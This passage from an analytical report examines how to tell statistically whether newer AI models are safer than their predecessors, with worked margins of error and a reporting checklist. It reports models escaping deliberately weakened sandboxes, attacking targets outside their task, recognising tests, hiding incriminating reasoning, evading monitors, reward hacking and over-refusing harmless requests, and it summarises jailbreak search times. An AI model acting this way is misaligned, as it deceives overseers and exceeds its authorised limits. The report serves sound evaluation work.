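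According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, this status exempts developers from publishing summaries of their safety reports. Under the code, it also exempts them from independent external evaluation. Because the condition covers every benchmark, a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. But the code gives no number for the negligible margin or for the "sufficiently wide safety margin" it requires to account for uncertainty. If a developer took "within a negligible margin of error" to mean "not significantly higher", a small and noisy test would make the condition easier to meet. A non-inferiority test would prevent this. The code's glossary does list large samples, statistical significance and statistical power among the signs of a rigorous evaluation.

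Other official guidance mostly does not say how large a change should count as an improvement. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes both the interpretation of results and the testing of safeguards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, focuses on capabilities, as quoted in *NIST benchmark reliability*. In its summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, NIST writes that no single formula fits every evaluation and asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they mean. MLCommons publishes numerical boundaries for its AILuminate grades, but these grade models relative to a reference and do not test a change between generations.

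*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a system for scoring benchmarks themselves. It lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people who use it to make decisions, including presenting scores without uncertainty, and 196 countermeasures. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. A benchmark earns points when its makers reduce either. For example, unlimited runs by developers have a severity of 0.8. Restricting runs on demand cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, so the risk (severity times likelihood) falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

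BenchRisk scored 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on five dimensions, including consistency and longevity (how well a benchmark stays useful over time). AILuminate had the highest mean, at 74. Two benchmarks from HELM Safety scored lower, with means of 49 for BBQ, which got 0 for longevity, and 30 for AnthropicRedTeam. These scores rest on expert judgement. Five reviewers who scored BBQ separately agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.53), and people who worked on BenchRisk also worked on AILuminate and BBQ. A good BenchRisk score shows that a benchmark's makers have guarded against known problems, but not that a particular difference between two models is large enough to count as an improvement.

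### A reporting checklist

Many researchers don't report even the basics. *Ask Which, Not How Good* audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for such tests, recommends paired comparisons, confidence intervals on differences and a minimum sample size. A developer or tester who claims that a newer model is safer should report:

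1. **The systems:** the exact model versions, filters, system prompts, reasoning settings and test dates.
2. **The test:** the benchmark editions, any changes between them, and how the tester linked the scores.
3. **The plan:** the primary score, smallest important change and non-inferiority margins, with the date on which the tester fixed them.
4. **The change:** its size and 95% interval, and what it is measured against.
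5. **The items:** how many there are, how many templates or sources they come from, and on how many each model passed where the other failed.
6. **The error budget:** the contribution of items, clusters, runs, judges and linking to the smallest detectable change.
7. **The judge:** its sensitivity and false-positive rate for each model separately.
8. **The attacks:** the number of attempts per request, and the model on which the testers developed them.
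9. **The components:** every score in the composite, its weight and the result of its non-inferiority test.
10. **The comparisons:** every benchmark and model version tested, including unpublished results, and the correction for multiple comparisons.
11. **Possible bias:** evidence about leaked prompts and recognition of tests, with an estimate of how far each could have moved the result.
12. **The verdict:** improved, worse, practically equivalent or inconclusive.

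## What published comparisons between generations support

Public reports on real models seldom contain everything on that checklist, so readers often have to calculate the margin of error themselves. Unless stated otherwise, the margins in this section are calculated as if items were independent and each model had its own set of items, and they include only sampling error. Pairing would narrow them, while clustering and judge error would widen them. "Improvement" and "deterioration" mean that a change exceeds its margin on the named test, and anything else is "undecided". Judging whether a change is also large enough to matter requires a threshold that the tester set beforehand.

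### Three generations of Claude Mythos

Some changes are so large that the missing details hardly matter. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

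With 1,800 scenarios and one run of each, the margins of error are:

Mythos 5 to 5.1: 1.96 × √((0.39 × 0.61 + 0.21 × 0.79) / 1,800) = 2.9 points
Mythos 5.1 to 5.2: 1.96 × √((0.21 × 0.79 + 0.031 × 0.969) / 1,800) = 2.0 points

The rate of rule-breaking fell by about 18 percentage points each time. Many of the 1,800 scenarios may be variants of one another, but the second drop would exceed its margin of error even if they were equivalent to only 24 independent scenarios. The first drop would exceed its margin if they were equivalent to about 48. Anthropic's Siren test gave lower rates for Mythos 5 and 5.1, but there, too, Mythos 5.1 broke the rules about half as often as Mythos 5.

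Test recognition is a more serious objection. Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 escaped equally often when they suspected nothing, and never when they recognised a test, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise at least 85% of the scenarios for recognition to explain the whole drop from 21% to 3.1%. That is a high share, but a model can recognise a test without saying so, and no published figure rules it out. Mythos 5.2 clearly improved on the test, but the size of the improvement in ordinary use is uncertain.

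Mythos 5.2 is also more capable. A Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that its vulnerability discovery metrics in scans of Firefox were roughly double those of Mythos 5.1. An escape by the newer model could therefore do more harm, but the average harm per escape would have to rise nearly sevenfold to offset the lower escape rate.

On the same test, Opus 5.5, from another Claude product line, escaped in 3.3% of scenarios. Its 0.2-point difference from Mythos 5.2 amounts to about four scenarios and has a margin of error of 1.1 points, so the test doesn't show which of the two is safer.

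Anthropic also reported about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early use, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the classifiers still stop the dangerous requests. Showing that they do requires a non-inferiority test on attacks, with a stated margin. The mix of requests may also have differed between the two models.

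### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI states in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and introduces a new suite of alignment evaluations. The suite can support this claim only if OpenAI ran both models on it.

OpenAI also used regression tests to check that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. These tests can confirm that old fixes still work, but they cover a fixed list of attacks that OpenAI already knew about when it trained Astra, so passing them is weak evidence of resistance to unfamiliar attacks. To test for those, OpenAI ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest internal attackers. If these attackers were stronger than the ones it used on Sol, an equal attack success rate would mean that Astra is more resistant, and a higher rate would be hard to interpret.

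Outside testing points the other way. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models could attack targets outside the scope of their task. A pre-release version of Astra did so without being asked in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3%.

If AISI ran both models equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that produces both percentages after rounding is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The rise of 22.9 points then has a margin of error of 14.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 38 points. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on the normal approximation, gives a p-value of 0.006. The same percentages from more runs would be stronger evidence.

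The verdict of deterioration assumes at least 48 runs per model and would be weaker if the models had unequal numbers of runs. Seven attacks in 24 runs and one in 16, for example, produce the same percentages, but a difference based on so few runs would not be significant. The verdict also applies only to situations like the simulated ones. If all the runs took place in one or two environments, they show a difference there but not how the models compare elsewhere.

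The two results are compatible, since a model can improve on most alignment tests and get worse at staying within its task. But a rise of this size would exceed any reasonable non-inferiority margin, so "better aligned" can't mean better on every component. AISI tested with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so this finding is about the model itself. The classifiers are on for customers who use Astra through OpenAI's service, so the difference could be smaller for them.

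Astra's awareness of tests is a reason to doubt the alignment scores. Citing the system card, the AI policy publication Transformer reports that Astra can also manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. That reasoning may therefore not show how often Astra recognises a test.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. In the passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI also reports more signs of evaluation awareness and says that the newer model is better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. thezvi infers that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because evaluations tend to become more misleading. That would be right if recognizing tests raises the newer model's scores. But Hsu and Arnesen found that agents that guess a test's purpose wrongly can also score worse than they would in real use, so the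 direction of the bias needs checking on each test. Without a stated margin, similar performance could mean that the models are practically equivalent or only that the test found no difference.

### What developers put in their system cards

Anthropic's system cards usually compare a new model with its predecessor and include unfavourable results as well as favourable ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests about as well as Opus 4.8 and resisted prompt injection better. It was more accurate overall but made up facts slightly more often. The executive summary states these comparisons in words, without intervals, item counts or the number of repeats. Unless noted otherwise, the results come from the final version of the model with its safeguards on. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

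Words such as "comparable" are hard to check because they have no fixed margin. If Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 each failed on 1% of 1,000 harmful requests, the measured difference would be zero, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points, so the true failure rate could have nearly doubled.

Internal monitoring can detect smaller changes. Opus 5 tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in under 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, and Mythos 5 did so about as often. Detecting a drop from 0.01% to 0.005% takes about 470,000 completions per model. Almost no benchmarks are that large, but a company's staff could generate that many completions in ordinary work. However, employees may give the newer model different tasks, and monitoring may miss some attempts.

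Other cards report specific losses:

- For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour, comparable to that of Opus 4.5, with increases in some kinds.
- Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did about as well as earlier models on most harmful and sensitive prompts, but Anthropic saw regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm.
- Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, and Anthropic noted minor regressions in resistance to harmful system prompts.
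- On the standard safety tests, Anthropic called the results for Mythos 5.1 mixed compared with Mythos 5.

A developer has little reason to invent a regression, so these admissions deserve more trust than equally vague claims of progress, but they still don't give the size of the change. The self-harm case also shows that whether a new model is less safe can depend on the product. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service. A company that builds on the model directly, with its own system prompt, would not automatically get that update.

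Tests rarely stay the same from one card to the next. For Opus 5, Anthropic introduced a new set of election conversations, revised its test of influence campaigns and added two cyber benchmarks. It seems to have run Opus 4.8 on the new election conversations too, since the card compares the two models on them. But a reader who combines numbers from several cards to find a trend may be comparing results from different tests.

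In 2025 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, and concluded that Opus 4.1 refused such requests more reliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included a drop of almost the same size. According to *Section 8*, hugobowne's summary of the card's appendix, Mythos Preview scored 97.84%, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6.

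If each test used 1,000 independent prompts per model, and run-and-judge shifts had a standard deviation of half a point, as in the worked example, the margins would be 1.57 points for the rise of 1.49 and 1.44 points for the fall of 1.4. Both changes would be slightly smaller than their margins. Anyone who accepts the rise as an improvement should also accept the fall as a deterioration, unless other evidence distinguishes them. With about 1,200 prompts per model, both changes would exceed their margins.

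hugobowne lists three changes between earlier system cards and the one for Mythos Preview: Anthropic added a category on illegal and controlled substances, split suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged two categories on child sexual exploitation. If the score for Opus 4.6 comes from the older version, a difficult new category could explain why Mythos Preview scored lower. With twelve equally weighted categories, for example, an 82% pass rate on the new one would lower the average by 1.4 points even if nothing else had changed. If Anthropic reran Opus 4.6 on the new version, the category changes cannot explain the difference.

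It is also not always clear how large a change would alter a decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card for the 5.2 models, thezvi asks what higher number would have crossed Anthropic's threshold for dangerous biological capability. Graders estimated that reproducing teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. thezvi agrees with that decision but describes such judgements as a matter of "vibes". If Anthropic published a threshold in advance, readers could check its judgement as well as the number.

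### Twenty-five scenarios of reward hacking

On Gray Swan's tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. OpenAI released the two models together, so these rates don't show a change between generations. The tracker's front page gives neither the rate for GPT-6 Astra, the older model in the Astra line, nor the number of runs per scenario. Even with both figures, the small number of scenarios (25) would limit what a reader could conclude.

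How wide the interval is depends on where the cheating happened. Take two extreme cases that both give Astra a rate of 0.8%:

- Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. With 100 runs per scenario, or 2,500 in all, the standard error is √(0.008 × 0.992 / 2,500) = 0.18 points.
- Astra cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The standard deviation between scenarios is four points, and the standard error is 4 / √25 = 0.8 points.

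In the second case the standard error is as large as the rate. Running the same scenarios 1,000 times each would not reduce it, because the uncertainty is about how often other scenarios would elicit the behavior. The normal approximation also fails here, since an interval of 0.8 ± 1.6 points includes negative rates.

The 0.3-point gap between Astra and Sol is inconclusive. If both models cheat evenly across scenarios, it would take about 8,000 runs per model, or 320 per scenario, for the gap to exceed its margin of error. If the cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios, even that many runs would establish a difference only on these 25 scenarios.

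Even a much higher rate for the predecessor might not settle the question. Suppose GPT-6 Astra had cheated in half the runs of two scenarios and never elsewhere. Its average would be 4%, five times its successor's, but with 25 scenarios the margin of error on that average alone would be about 5.7 points. A simpler check is to count the scenarios in which each model cheated more than the other. If the newer model cheated more in none, it would need to have cheated less in at least six for the difference to be significant, as with the six failures on SimpleSafetyTests. Readers could do this count if the 25 scenario rates were published.

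A predecessor's missing score can't be replaced with its score from another test. The Center for AI Safety measures similar behaviour with a benchmark called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Gemini's probability of cheating on CheatBench as 75%, whereas Gray Swan reports 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The article doesn't name the version of Gemini, but the difference is so large that the choice of tasks, or the definition of cheating, probably explains much of it. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit the behaviour.

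### What a successor would need on HELM Safety

The HELM Safety scores that the Future of Life Institute published cover one model from each of six developers, so they contain no pair of successive generations. They do allow a reader to calculate how much a successor would have to gain. With 1,000 items each for BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam, and the other three benchmarks at their usual sizes, the smallest detectable changes in the composite are:

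| Model | Composite | Separate items | Same items, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.982 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.914 | 0.017 | 0.012 |

The threshold is higher for Gemini because it passes only 65% of HarmBench items, and scores in that range have more sampling error. GPT-5's successor needs a smaller gain, but even a perfect score would add only 0.018, and judge error could easily account for half of that. These figures use the pass-fail formula, which slightly overstates the sampling error of graded responses.

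HELM Safety is still the easiest of these sources to use properly, because its item-level results are public. For any two generations on the leaderboard, a reader can count the items that only one model passed and calculate the paired margin of error. A sound comparison takes both models' results from the same version of HELM Safety and looks at HarmBench's copyright requests separately.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

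Progress can be measured by how long an attack takes as well as by pass rates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes for the first system, using a publicly known vulnerability, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute describes this as a fortyfold difference.

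The result has no error bar, but a rough one can be calculated by assuming that a jailbreak is equally likely to turn up in each further minute of work. Search times then follow an exponential distribution, which is very spread out. With one search per system, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to that ratio multiplied by 39. The observed ratio is 42 (seven hours against ten minutes), so the interval runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. Under this assumption, the second system was almost certainly harder to break, but the difference could be slight or a factor of a thousand. If search times vary less than an exponential distribution implies, the interval is narrower.

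The first search took only ten minutes partly because the vulnerability was already public, and it would have taken longer otherwise. In the other direction, the experts had up to six months more practice by the second test, which should have made the second search faster. Unlike a pass rate on a saturated benchmark, search time keeps rising as safeguards improve, and it relates directly to the effort an attack takes.

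This is evidence of progress among leading systems, but not between generations. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't name the two systems, and they may come from different developers. That matters because, in its other tests, some very recent releases gave way to basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, while others took specialists many hours to break. Jailbreaking the same model also took much more effort for biological requests than for other kinds. A developer that improved only its biological safeguards could therefore claim a fortyfold gain while leaving its other defences unchanged.

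The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also found little relation between general capability and robustness to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). There is therefore little reason to expect a more capable successor to have stronger safeguards by default. The institute attributes differences in robustness mainly to how much effort companies put into defences.

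### Lamb-Bench and the claim that newer is not safer

Pessimistic claims can also rest on weak evidence. In *Are AI Models Getting Safer?*, Pelaseyed (2025) argued that newer models are not automatically safer. Pelaseyed co-founded Superagent, which sells security tools for AI agents, and used the company's benchmark, Lamb-Bench. In this benchmark, an attack model tries to break an agent that runs on the model under test. The score averages three pass rates, for resistance to hostile prompts, protection of private data and factual accuracy.

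Successive GPT models scored 69 (GPT-4), 87 (GPT-4o), 74 (GPT-4.1), 83 (GPT-5) and 79 (GPT-5.1). Claude Sonnet fell from 83 for version 3.5 to 76 for version 4.5, with scores of 78 and 79 in between. A later table, Superagent's *Lamb-Bench*, lists GPT-4o at 87, GPT-5 at 83 and GPT-5.2 at 82. Neither page gives the number of tests or a margin of error.

Because the number of tests per model is missing, the table shows how many each change would require, treating the score as one pass rate over independent tests. The third column gives the number at which the observed change would just exceed its margin of error. The fourth gives the number needed for 80% power if the true change were as large as the observed one.

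| Comparison | Change | Tests to exceed the margin | Tests for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | +18 | 40 | 80 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | −13 | 70 | 140 |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | +9 | 160 | 320 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | −4 | 610 | 1,250 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | −4 | 740 | 1,500 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | +3 | 1,340 | 2,730 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | −1 | 11,100 | 22,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.5 Sonnet | −7 | 250 | 520 |

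Superagent publishes one example, labelled test case 123. If the numbering is consecutive, there are at least 123 tests, and 123 would be enough to detect the first two changes but none of the others. The attack model adapts to its target, so two models don't face identical tests, and pairing their results by test would help less than on a fixed benchmark.

One real decline is enough to show that newer models are not automatically safer, and a fairly small number of tests would establish the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Establishing the later ranking of GPT-4o above GPT-5 above GPT-5.2 would take far more tests. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, half-point shifts due to the run and the judge would alone bring the margin of error to about one point. Superagent also rounds scores to whole numbers, so an 83 and an 82 could differ by almost nothing.

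Pelaseyed also points out that both product lines have fallen from their safety peaks. A later model is likely to score below the best earlier one even if safety has not changed. Among five equally safe models, random error would give the newest a lower score than the best in 80% of cases. The downward trend in Claude Sonnet is better evidence of a decline because it uses all four scores. A straight line through them falls by two points per release, and with about 320 independent tests per model, that slope would exceed its margin of error.

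Even then, the cause would be unclear, because factual accuracy makes up a third of the score. A model could lose four points by becoming 12 points less accurate while resisting attacks just as well. The three separate pass rates would show whether that happened. Some pairs in the later table also don't fit a general decline. Opus 4.6 scores one point above Opus 4.5, and Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5 both score 81.

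### The cases together

The table gives changes in percentage points unless stated otherwise. For the sandbox, attack and reward-hacking tests, lower is safer. The table marks assumed item counts, and a different count could change the verdict.

| Older to newer model | Test | Items or runs | Older | Newer | Change (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | Weak sandbox | 1,800 | 39% | 21% | −18.0 (−20.9 to −15.1) | Improvement |
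| Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 | Weak sandbox | 1,800 | 21% | 3.1% | −17.9 (−19.9 to −15.9) | Improvement |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | Blocked requests in use | Not given | – | 55% fewer | No interval | Undecided |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Simulated attacks outside the task | 48 (assumed) | 6.3% | 29.2% | +22.9 (+8.3 to +37.5) | Deterioration |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's alignment suite | Not given | – | "Better aligned" | No interval | Undecided |
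| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's alignment tests | Not given | – | Similar on most | No interval | Undecided |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Reward hacking | 25 scenarios | – | 0.8% | No interval | Undecided |
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 | Harmful requests | 1,000 (assumed) | 97.27% | 98.76% | +1.5 (−0.1 to +3.1) | Undecided |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview (new product line) | Harmful requests, changed test | 1,000 (assumed) | 99.2% | 97.84% | −1.4 (−2.8 to 0.0) | Undecided |
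| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Harmful requests | Not given | – | Comparable | No interval | Undecided |
| Two unnamed systems | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | One search each | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 42 times (1.1 to 1,600) | Improvement, but perhaps not one product line |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | Lamb-Bench | 300 (assumed) | 87 | 74 | −13 (−19 to −7) | Deterioration |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | Lamb-Bench | 300 (assumed) | 74 | 83 | +9 (+2 to +16) | Improvement |
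| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Lamb-Bench | 300 (assumed) | 83 | 82 | −1 (−7 to +5) | Undecided |
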